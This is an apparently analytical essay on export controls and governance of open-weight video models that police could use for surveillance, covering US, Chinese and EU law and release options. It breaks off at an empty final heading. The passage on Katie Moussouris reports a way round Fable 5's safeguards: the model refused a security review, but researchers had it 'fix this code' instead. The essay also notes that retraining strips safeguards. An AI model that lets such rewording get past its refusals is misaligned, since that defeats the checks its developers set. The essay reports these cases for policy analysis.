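A spyware company is also easier to stop once found, because its customers need its continued help. Amnesty International's Elina Castillo Jiménez told Starks that NSO operates Pegasus's delivery infrastructure and must work closely with the customer to keep the spyware running. The police in the example depend on the integrator for repairs and new features, but not on the model's developer. If sanctions drove the integrator out of business, another company could download the same weights and take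 over the contract.

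## Why published model weights fall outside export controls

The integrator in the example downloads its model from a public website, which American law treats differently from a sale. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not apply to "published" software or technology, meaning material that its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. The United States has made two exceptions, for encryption software and for files that machines can use to make guns. It has made none for AI models, although it tried to control some of them in 2025 and 2026.

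### The American test

A lawyer advising the US developer would ask three questions in this order:

1. Is the model subject to the EAR? It is if it is in the United States or originated there, wherever it is now. Some foreign-made items are also subject to the EAR because they contain enough controlled American content or are the product of certain American technology.
2. Has the developer published it? If so, the EAR no longer apply.
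3. Does an exception bring it back under the rules? The only candidates are the exceptions for encryption and gun files.

The lawyer would consider the control list, the destination and the customer only if the model was still subject to the EAR after these three steps. Publication therefore removes both the item controls and the controls on uses and users, which apply to other American products even if they are not on the control list (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). For example, Hikvision's entry on the Entity List covers every item subject to the EAR. The developer would need a licence to email Hikvision a private copy of the weights, but Hikvision can download the public copy like anyone else.

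An owner can publish something by posting it on an open website, handing it out at a conference that anyone may attend, or selling it by subscription to anyone who wants it. The upload itself needs no licence. For many years, BIS told researchers that the rules did not cover technology made public by the transaction itself. The exclusion for published material covers both "software" and "technology", so how model weights are classified between the two makes no difference.

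The terms of release can affect whether a model counts as published. A licence that forbids police surveillance still lets people pass the model on, so the developer has probably published it. If the licence forbids people to share the weights, the model would probably stay under the EAR. The regulations do not settle the case of a developer who checks each applicant's identity and turns some away. That developer has arguably not made the weights available to the public, so this sensible precaution could make the model subject to the EAR.

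The Wassenaar list's general notes contain a similar exemption for software and technology in the public domain, which covers even copyrighted material. The notes make no exceptions for encryption or gun files, so the American rules are stricter on this point. The EU's list repeats the notes, but because they belong to the list, it is less clear whether they also limit catch-all controls such as Article 5. This uncertainty does not affect the developer of the example model, because the model does not meet the definition in Article 5.

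### Encryption software in the 1990s

Until the end of 1996, the US State Department controlled most strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the human-readable form of a program. The department classified Snuffle as a munition that he needed a licence to export, and he sued in 1995.

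The controls depended heavily on the medium. In 1994 the department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could freely export *Applied Cryptography*, a book that printed the source code of several encryption programs, but needed a licence to export a floppy disk containing the same code. Anyone abroad could buy the book and type in the programs.

President Clinton moved most encryption software to the Commerce Department's export rules in late 1996. Those rules already excluded published software, but Commerce made an exception for encryption. Source code stayed under control even after its author posted it on the internet, although printed copies were exempt.

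Bernstein won in the trial court, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. They found the licensing scheme to be an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion without adequate deadlines or court review.

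The court withdrew the decision to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional. Neither case therefore established a right to publish code that the government wants to control.

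Since 2000, people have been able to post encryption source code without a licence. At first they had to email the web address to the government, but in 2021 BIS dropped this requirement for software that uses standard cryptography. The government relaxed the rules in 2000 partly because of the lawsuits, but also because American software companies had been losing business to foreign competitors that could sell strong encryption. A control on open-weight models would create the same problem.

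### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department ordered the group to take them down, but people had already downloaded about 100,000 copies, and other websites continued to host the files.

Years of lawsuits followed. In January 2020 the government moved most non-military firearms from the State Department's rules to the EAR, whose exclusion for published material would have exempted the files from control. Commerce therefore added a second exception to that exclusion. It covers software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that holds the working mechanism), if someone posts it online in a format ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. A federal judge blocked the transfer of these files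 to the EAR, and an appeals court overturned that order in 2021.

This exception is much narrower than the one for encryption. A book about gunsmithing remains uncontrolled, as does a drawing that a machine cannot use directly. Commerce was trying to control files that a machine can use directly without controlling information that people read.

Model weights resemble the gun files more than they resemble Bernstein's source code. A computer loaded with the example model's weights can follow people through video, but reading those billions of numbers does not teach a person how to do it. A government could copy the wording of the gun file rule and control weights "ready for" use in a system that re-identifies people.

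Firearms were already on the control list when the gun rule was made, but the example model is not. A rule that only removed the published exclusion for weights would make the model subject to the EAR but leave it off the list, so most customers could still receive it without a licence. A control on open weights would therefore need both a list entry describing the model and an exception to the published exclusion.

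Requiring a licence to post a gun file openly amounts to a ban, because the applicant cannot name the recipients, and the same would be true of model weights.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the first American control on the weights of general AI models, as part of a wider rule on advanced chips known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The new list entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That was roughly double the amount used for the most advanced models of the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), so the rule would not have affected any existing model.

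Exporters would have needed a licence to send weights to any destination, although companies from 18 close allies could have received them under an exception if they stored them securely. BIS would normally have refused other foreign applicants.

The rule excluded open-weight models. It also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model, because restricting a closed model does little if foreign buyers can download an equally good one. Each stronger open release would therefore have raised the threshold for closed models.

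BIS anticipated that companies might take an open model, train it further and keep the result private. It controlled such a model if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. Suppose an open model used 8 × 10^25 operations and a company added 3 × 10^25:

- Total: 8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26
- 25% of the total: 2.75 × 10^25

The added training exceeds both figures, so the company would have needed a licence to send the new weights abroad. The integrator's training in the example would fall far below both figures, because adapting a video model to a police force's cameras takes a tiny fraction of the original training.

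The threshold was also a poor measure of surveillance ability. It was meant to catch the most advanced general models, but Qwen3.6-27B, which beat specialised re-identification software, ran on two graphics processors. A control based on the number of operations used in training would probably miss models small enough for an integrator to use.

Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule. It formally did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November, which states that the government never enforced the rule. The new regulation focuses on computing power, requiring licences for advanced chips going to data centres that the exporter knows will supply large amounts of it to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

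### The June 2026 order

The next attempt concerned Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had never published. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export them or to release them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

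Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. Commerce acted after a company reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the workaround as a route to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) set out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

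Two weeks later, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and Anthropic's foreign employees to work on it. Commerce withdrew the order altogether after 18 days.

### Is using a model an export?

Customers used Fable 5 by sending prompts to Anthropic's servers and receiving answers, and they never received its weights. The order was lawful only if answering prompts this way counted as an export, or if giving access to a foreign national inside the United States counted as a "deemed export".

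A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that access to a model qualifies. BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology was not a release. BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies had relied on.

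The government's best reply is that access to a model might transfer some of its abilities even though the weights stay where they are. In distillation, someone sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can use it to reconstruct something like the source code.

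Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary for developing or using a controlled hacking tool. This argument supports controlling particular answers more strongly than banning all access. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not say which controlled items the models were needed for, and that the regulations use the narrower word "required".

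Congress had also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026. The bill seems to imply that BIS lacked this power, though supporters of the order could call it a clarification. The courts had little time to decide whether BIS had it, because an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June and Commerce withdrew the order about a week later.

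The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the published exclusion because so many people used its software. That seems doubtful, because people outside the company could pay for answers but could not obtain the model or pass it on.

Anthropic received the order even though it could monitor how people used Fable 5, refuse customers and switch the model off. A developer that had posted equivalent weights would have been much harder to reach with such an order, because its model would no longer have been subject to the EAR. These orders could therefore give developers a reason to publish their weights, which would remove the control that officials wanted to use.

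BIS might send a developer a letter before the model weights are published, while they are still subject to the EAR. It could argue that uploading them to a site open to foreigners is an export that needs a licence. The developer would answer that publication takes the weights outside the rules, as BIS used to tell researchers. No court has decided this for model weights.

### Katie Moussouris's criticism

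Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty specialist who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls, read the research paper that described the way around the safeguards. She reported in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave the models code containing known or planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

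Moussouris argued that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is ordinary defensive work, and that Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to do this without making it worse at repairing software. She compared the order with the 2013 intrusion software controls, whose wording threatened vulnerability disclosure until researchers won exemptions. The comparison is fair with respect to the harm to defenders, who lost access immediately and had no exemption.

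She also argued that the order would not impede attackers, because foreign and open-weight models beyond American control would match these abilities within months. After the models returned, Moussouris wrote that the cut-off had inconvenienced Chinese developers but had not slowed them down. The 18-day interruption was too short to show much either way. Commerce might reply that a delay of even a few months gives defenders time to repair their systems, but this order stopped many defenders from using the models.

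The delay would matter less for the example model. Developers can fix a software flaw before attackers exploit it, but a protester cannot change her face or the way she walks. A few months' delay would help her only if lawmakers used the time to restrict what the police may do.

### Are weights speech?

If the government did extend export controls to published weights, developers would probably challenge the change under the First Amendment. The outcome would depend largely on whether a court saw the weights as expression or as part of a machine.

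An essay in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, argues that large language models are made from human expression and should be treated as "pure speech". A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which few restrictions survive. Under that test, the government must prove that a restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary.

Rozenshtein (2024) takes the opposite view in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that people write and read source code partly to communicate with one another, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. This distinguishes weights from the code in Bernstein's case, because the judges who ruled for Bernstein relied on how cryptographers used source code to communicate.

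Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between these two. A chatbot may offer opinions that its developers reject, so its answers are not obviously messages from one person to another. But according to the essay, some laws on AI systems could still violate the First Amendment.

The "pure speech" argument is weaker for the example model than for a chatbot. The model answers in words, but the functions that worry people turn images of passers-by into vectors and compare them. A university lab that publishes weights so that others can check its results would have a better claim than a company distributing the same weights as a product.

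Courts can also apply a less demanding standard to code that counts as speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. Under this standard, the government must show that its rule advances an important interest without restricting much more speech than it needs to. A narrowly written control on re-identification weights might meet the second requirement. The first would be hard to meet if equally good foreign models were still easy to download.

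Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The Bernstein decision suggests that these would include clear standards, firm deadlines and prompt court review. BIS's present system would need changes, because Congress exempted the agency's decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging government agencies.

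Treasury sanctions would not avoid the problem. The Harvard essay notes that the main sanctions law bars controls on "informational materials", a limit Congress did not include in the export control law.

### Models from outside the United States

The first question in the American test is whether the item is subject to US rules. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including the Qwen models that performed well on long video and re-identification. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. US controls on American weights would not stop the integrator from using these models.

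The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended American law to some foreign models because their developers had trained them on controlled American chips. It covered only closed weights, however, and BIS has now rescinded it. The government has some power over Hugging Face because an American company runs it. But even if officials ordered the site to remove a Chinese model, the integrator could download it from ModelScope, Alibaba's own site.

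In July 2026 the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models, and most of the AI industry opposed the idea in an open letter organised by Nvidia (Masnick, 2026, Techdirt). A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would not affect a police supplier abroad. The administration has since written a framework for AI models but has not published it, so it is unclear which models it covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

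China keeps its own catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The 2025 revision, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), mainly added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies in large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November.

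The table shows how the proposal would treat different ways of supplying AI abroad, based on the announcement and answers from a commerce ministry spokesperson.

| Activity | Treatment under the Chinese proposal |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| A new open-source release of restricted AI technology | Automatic licence, almost as soon as the developer applies |
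| Installing a restricted model on servers abroad | Licence needed, but automatic in lower-risk cases such as the developer's own cloud |
| Access to a restricted model through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code by itself | Export banned |

The Chinese proposal is nearly the reverse of the American position in June. The US government treated use of a hosted model as an export, while American law does not restrict published weights. The Chinese proposal would leave hosted access unrestricted but require formal approval, however quick, for new open-source releases of restricted technology. Beijing could later slow or stop these releases by making approval less automatic, without writing a new kind of control.

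AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Under such restrictions, foreign integrators would have to wait longer for better Chinese models, but would keep the weights they had already downloaded.

The Chinese controls would not serve as a human rights check. The ministry's stated concerns are national security, misuse and loss of control over AI, and its explanation does not address whether a foreign police force might use a model against dissidents. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register each transfer and provide the recipient's details, the destination and the intended use. If this requirement extends to open-source releases, developers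 will have no particular recipient to name.

### The example model under American law

The developer is American and trained the model in the United States, so the model is subject to the EAR before its release. Posting it for anyone to download and pass on makes it published, which takes it outside the EAR. The exceptions for encryption software and files for making guns don't apply, so the integrator needs no American licence to obtain it.

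Small changes to the facts change the first part of the answer:

| Situation | Subject to the EAR? |
|---|---|
| The integrator downloads the public weights | No, because the developer has published them |
| The developer emails the weights to a foreign tester before release | Yes, because they are not yet public |
| The developer makes a private version for the police force's cameras | Yes, because nobody has published that version |
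| The integrator adapts the public weights itself, abroad | Probably not, because it started from published material |
| The police use the model through the developer's website | Doubtful, and disputed since June 2026 |
| The integrator downloads a Chinese open-weight model instead | No, because it is published |

A model can be subject to the EAR without its developer needing a licence. BIS never adopted its 2024 facial recognition proposal, so neither the early copy nor the private version would match an entry on the control list. The developer would need a licence if the recipient was on the Entity List or in a country under a broad embargo, or if BIS sent the developer an "is informed" letter. An American company could legally build the private version and send it to an unlisted police force in most countries.

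Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. In the example, those chokepoints would be the integrator's purchases of graphics processors and face-matching software, and any help it wants from the developer's engineers.

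## Ways to govern open-weight perception models before and after release

A developer gives up most of its influence over a model when it uploads the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, notes that nobody can recall published weights and that users can bypass a model's safeguards by retraining it. Measures taken before release therefore affect every later user, including harmless ones, while measures taken afterwards require finding harmful users one at a time.

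### Keeping the weights on the developer's servers

The strictest option is hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights and customers send video and questions to the developer. According to an essay on model outputs in Just Security, someone who holds the weights can run a model without restrictions, modify it or study it to build a competitor. A customer of a hosted service can do much less. The integrator would need an account, and the police footage would pass through the developer's computers, so the developer could notice searches for protesters and close the account.

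Companies that host their own models have refused requests and closed accounts. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4V, an early model that answered questions about images, refused more than 98% of test requests to identify people in photographs. In February 2025 the company closed ChatGPT accounts that had been used to debug code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media for protests against the Chinese government. But OpenAI's investigators believed the tool ran on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, which OpenAI could not shut off.

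Hosting burdens legitimate users. A care home, for example, would have to send footage of its residents to another company. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost it at once. The government lifted its order after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The episode shows that a provider can still change a hosted model after launch, but also that customers depend heavily on the provider and its government. Similarly, in 2023 OpenAI's model stopped describing people's faces to blind users of the app Be My Eyes, for privacy reasons.

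Customers can sometimes adapt a hosted model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, explain that OpenAI offers retraining through its own interface, but customers have to put their data on OpenAI's servers and accept limits on what they train the model to do.

### Vetted and staged release

The NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, describes a middle course called structured access, in which someone decides who may run the model, who may retrain it and who may build products with it. Another essay in Just Security proposes applying this model by model. Vetted researchers would receive all the components of the riskiest models, and everyone could download the other models. The essay recommends that an industry body or government oversee the decisions, because developers have a commercial interest in them.

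Vetting users works better for a hosted model than for downloadable weights. Since 2022, Microsoft has required customers to apply to use its face identification service and state their purpose, and it can withdraw access later. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied, but someone posted them on the forum 4chan about a week later.

A vetted release of the example model would probably exclude the integrator at first, because its main customer is a police force. It might also exclude a small group of war crimes investigators without the backing of a university or court. Turning applicants away might bring the model back under American export rules.

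In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps while looking for harm. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and reported no strong evidence of misuse before it published the largest. This method depends on misuse being visible. Researchers can find spam or malicious code, but a police force that searches its own footage leaves them little to find, so a lack of observed misuse in the first stage would be weak evidence that the next stage is safe.

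### Leaving identity data out of training

Developers could train models without image collections labelled by person or captions that name the people in photographs. This would make the models worse at matching people and at naming celebrities from memory.

The best evidence for this approach comes from work on biological threats. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues removed text about them from the training data of a small language model. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, far more than models with safeguards added at the end of training did.

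It would probably work less well for video. Knowledge about a virus is found in particular documents, whereas a model can learn to compare two people partly from ordinary images of clothes, bodies and movement. The police also have the data to restore the ability, because their cameras film the same people every day. The integrator could instead add SapiensID, the specialised re-identification model, to an otherwise unchanged system.

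Withdrawing data that is already public is harder still. In 2019 Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, a collection of campus camera footage that researchers used for re-identification, and Microsoft withdrew a large collection of celebrity faces. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found in 2021 that researchers were still using copies of both.

The burden on legitimate users is unusually uneven. A care home could still detect falls, but film editors, football analysts and war crimes investigators would lose the function they need.

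### Testing for identification and tracking

Before release, the developer could measure how well the model follows and recognises people. A test for the example model would need footage from several cameras, and the person being searched for should sometimes be absent so that testers can count false matches. The testers should then retrain the model on footage like a police force's and repeat the test. Further training raised Qwen3-Omni's long-video score by 13.3 points, so testing only the released weights could badly underestimate how capable the integrator's version will be.

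*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that governments should require safety testing of all models instead of banning Chinese ones. An article in Tech Policy Press adds that such reviews will be unenforceable unless governments can also ban the models that fail. It quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate American users. This objection is strong against banning a model that is already public, but weaker against reviewing a model before release, when no copies have spread. However, a review in one country does not delay developers in another.

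NIST's face recognition tests show that a public body can measure surveillance abilities reliably and repeatedly. Open-weight video models have no equivalent test, and a small academic lab might struggle to pay for one. A score alone would not settle whether to release a model, because the developer also has to know what the police can already do without it.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could do with the tools already available:

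marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how much risk open models add. They start with a specific threat, assess how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work, and then look for evidence that open models make it worse. They concluded that there was too little research to estimate the added risk for most threats.

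Suppose 60 suppliers worldwide could build a police system from existing open models, and each system identifies 40 government critics a year. The example model lets five more suppliers build one and raises each system's yearly number to 44.

- Without the release: 60 × 40 = 2,400 people
- With the release: 65 × 44 = 2,860 people
- Marginal harm: 460 people

In this invented example, 240 of the 460 additional people come from improving the 60 systems that would have existed anyway, so the common reply that the police could have used an Alibaba model is incomplete.

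Substitutes still matter a great deal. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes cheap, customisable competitors to closed models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot that customers can run themselves. If the example model is no better than these and no easier to use, its marginal risk is close to zero. But the developer in the example has gone further by combining tracking, re-identification and alerts in one package, which saves the integrator engineering work even if every part has a free substitute.

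The supply of substitutes could also shrink. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled they would rein in open-weight models. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. A developer that releases a model's weights because Chinese models are plentiful cannot undo the release if those models become scarce.

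Judging releases by marginal risk has a further weakness when many developers do it. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each release makes surveillance systems 5% more effective than they were before it. Each developer can accurately call its own contribution small, but together the releases make the systems about 63% more effective (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A government would therefore need to track the cumulative effect as well as the effect of each release.

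### Licence terms that forbid surveillance

Most licences for leading open video models would not forbid the integrator's project. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what the model is used for. Ai2 used the same licence for Molmo 2, but added that it intends the model for research and education under its responsible use guidelines. Meta's stricter licence for SAM 3 prohibits uses related to "military or warfare purposes" and "espionage", but it does not mention policing or the surveillance of a country's own citizens.

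A developer could add a license clause against identifying or tracking people in public places without their consent. It would cover a police surveillance system, but also a broadcaster tracking a footballer, unless the player's contract counted as consent, and an investigator tracking an officer through footage of a massacre. Limiting the clause to governments that repress their critics would exempt the broadcaster and the investigator, but a court would then have to decide which governments do that.

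Licences that restrict use also fall outside the usual definition of open source, which forbids discrimination by purpose. Nobel and colleagues make this point about Llama 3.2, whose licence lists prohibited uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission. Licence terms can also affect whether export controls apply. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), an open-weight model's exemption from the now-rescinded AI Diffusion Rule depended partly on its licence.

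Developers have rarely enforced these terms against misuse. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on Llama, although Meta's terms forbid military use. Meta called the use unauthorised, but the researchers already had the weights. Nobel and colleagues cite "badLlama", a version of Llama without its original safeguards, which plausibly broke Meta's licence. No developer appears to have sued anyone for using an open-weight model for surveillance.

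A lawsuit could succeed in principle. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that the author of free software for model railways could use copyright law to enforce the conditions of its licence. But courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which a training process produces, and the developer would have to find the integrator and sue it in a country where the police are its customer. A licence clause against surveillance use would mainly deter companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. It would also give the developer a clear reason to refuse requests for help with surveillance projects.

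### Where export controls can still act

After a model's weights are published, export controls can act only at what Khawam calls the right chokepoints. A chokepoint has to be something the integrator cannot copy and must get from a supplier that can identify the integrator. Published weights don't meet these conditions, but other parts of the police system do, to different degrees.

A government can require a licence to export a finished system, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed for facial recognition in 2024. An integrator whose government had adopted such a control would need a licence to sell the system to a neighbouring country, but not to sell it to its own country's police.

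**Sites that distribute weights.** An article in War on the Rocks proposes that Congress begin extending software liability to the distribution of AI models, but says it is unclear how far sites such as Hugging Face should be responsible for checking them. Lawfare reported that the Trump administration was weighing an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, by October 2026 the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List and was relying on narrower steps such as procurement bans. Removing a model from an American site would inconvenience a student more than an integrator, who needs to find only one copy.

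A company that rents out computing power has a continuing contract with each customer and can end it. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of the newspaper's first article, so Microsoft's action cut off one supplier but did not end the surveillance. The Remote Access Security Act, if Congress passes it, could bring cloud services under export controls. That could matter for training large models, but a police station can run a model that needs only two graphics processors on its own hardware.

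**Customisation and support.** Export rules can cover a private version of the model, and BIS's 2024 proposal would also have covered American engineers' help to certain security forces. Restricting this work would barely affect ordinary users, because few of them ask the developer to adapt a model for a foreign police force. But it would only slow the integrator, which can retrain the model without the developer's help.

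The Entity List can restrict a named integrator's purchases of processors and other American parts. Being listed hurt NSO much more than Hikvision, because NSO needed Western finance while Hikvision found Chinese suppliers.

These measures make a surveillance system more expensive or delay it, but the integrator can still build one. A third essay in Just Security reaches a similar conclusion about technology competition in general. It argues that export controls still impose real costs on makers of advanced chips, but are unlikely to decide who leads in AI when developers everywhere can adapt open models.

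### The EU's limits on use

A law on how a model is used applies whether the police downloaded the model, bought it or built it. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. "Remote" means identifying people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing them with a reference database. "Real-time" includes short delays, so an officer cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes.

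The ban has three exceptions:

- a search for a missing person or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- the prevention of a specific, imminent threat to life or of a terrorist attack
- a search for a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. In an emergency, the police can start before getting approval but must request it within 24 hours.

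The Act treats searches of recorded footage more leniently. Police looking for a particular suspect will generally need approval within 48 hours, and they may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. These duties belong to the Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the old deadline. The main dates are now:

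| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on real-time identification by police and on scraping faces |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for biometric systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
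| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A supplier that lawfully sells one unit before then can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. For systems meant for the police, the exemption ends no later than August 2030.

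The difference between live and recorded footage mattered in Hungary in 2025, when parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies. Attending a march falls far short of the four-year threshold for live identification, but a government could argue that it was comparing photographs after the event, which the Act did not yet regulate. Police later said they would not penalise the marchers, which left the legal question open.

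Police can also avoid limits on a technology by relying on someone else to use it. New Orleans restricted facial recognition in 2022, but The Washington Post reported in 2025 that a private camera network had been sending the city's officers live alerts about wanted people.

The ban on scraping covers AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or from camera footage. Clearview AI, an American company, built such a database from billions of photographs it collected from websites. European data protection authorities had already fined Clearview under older law, including €20 million each in France, Italy and Greece and €30.5 million in the Netherlands. The company has no European office and disputes their authority, so the fines have been hard to collect. The ban would not affect the police in the example even if they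 were in the EU, because they use photographs they already hold.

A search by clothing may also fall outside the Act's definition of biometric identification, which concerns a person's physical or behavioural features, so the ban might not apply if officers asked the example model to follow "the woman in the red coat" home from a protest.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone supplies them as high-risk systems or for a banned or specially regulated use. Developers of open general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but they need not prepare the technical documents that other developers must give regulators and companies building on their models. They lose this exemption if the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The developer in the example might therefore need a copyright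 policy under the Act, while a European integrator would be responsible for meeting the requirements for the finished police system.

The exemption also depends on the licence, which must let people use, modify and share the model freely. A licence that broadly bans surveillance could disqualify the model, although the Commission's 2025 guidance allows narrow safety restrictions.

The new ban on sexual images shows how legislators can give open developers a duty without banning open release. It applies when the prohibited output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Under the regulation's explanatory text, which mentions open-source releases, the steps required after reported misuse should take account of how the provider released the system. A similar rule for surveillance would be difficult to write. A developer can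 train a model to refuse to undress people in photographs, but tracking someone from camera to camera produces the same kind of output whether the person is a footballer or a dissident, so there is no distinct harmful output to train the model to refuse.

The Act also leaves a gap that export controls would have to fill. It bans police use of real-time identification but does not ban making such systems, so a European company can still build one for a foreign force. Amnesty International criticised the legislators for failing to stop exports of technology that the EU considers too harmful to use at home.

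### Codes for governments that buy surveillance tools

The Pall Mall Process, the British and French initiative on commercial hacking tools, published a voluntary Code of Practice for States in April 2025, and more than 20 governments backed it. The code asks governments to set legal limits on their own use of hacking tools, put that use under independent oversight, check suppliers before buying, and control exports. It also encourages them to support people harmed by the tools and to use their purchasing power to reward responsible companies.

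The code starts with the buyer, so it could be adapted to open-weight models. The police in the example never deal with the model's developer, but they sign a contract with the integrator. A government could require that contract to name the model, limit searches to specific crimes and require a record of each search. The code currently applies to hacking tools, so it would not cover this system.

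There is little evidence yet that the code has changed what governments buy, and the governments most likely to abuse surveillance have the least reason to join. Even a binding rule depends on the government that applies it. A 2023 US executive order barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had used for repression. In 2025 the US immigration agency revived a $2 million contract with the spyware company Paragon, after a pause to check whether the contract complied with the order.

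### The measures applied to the example model

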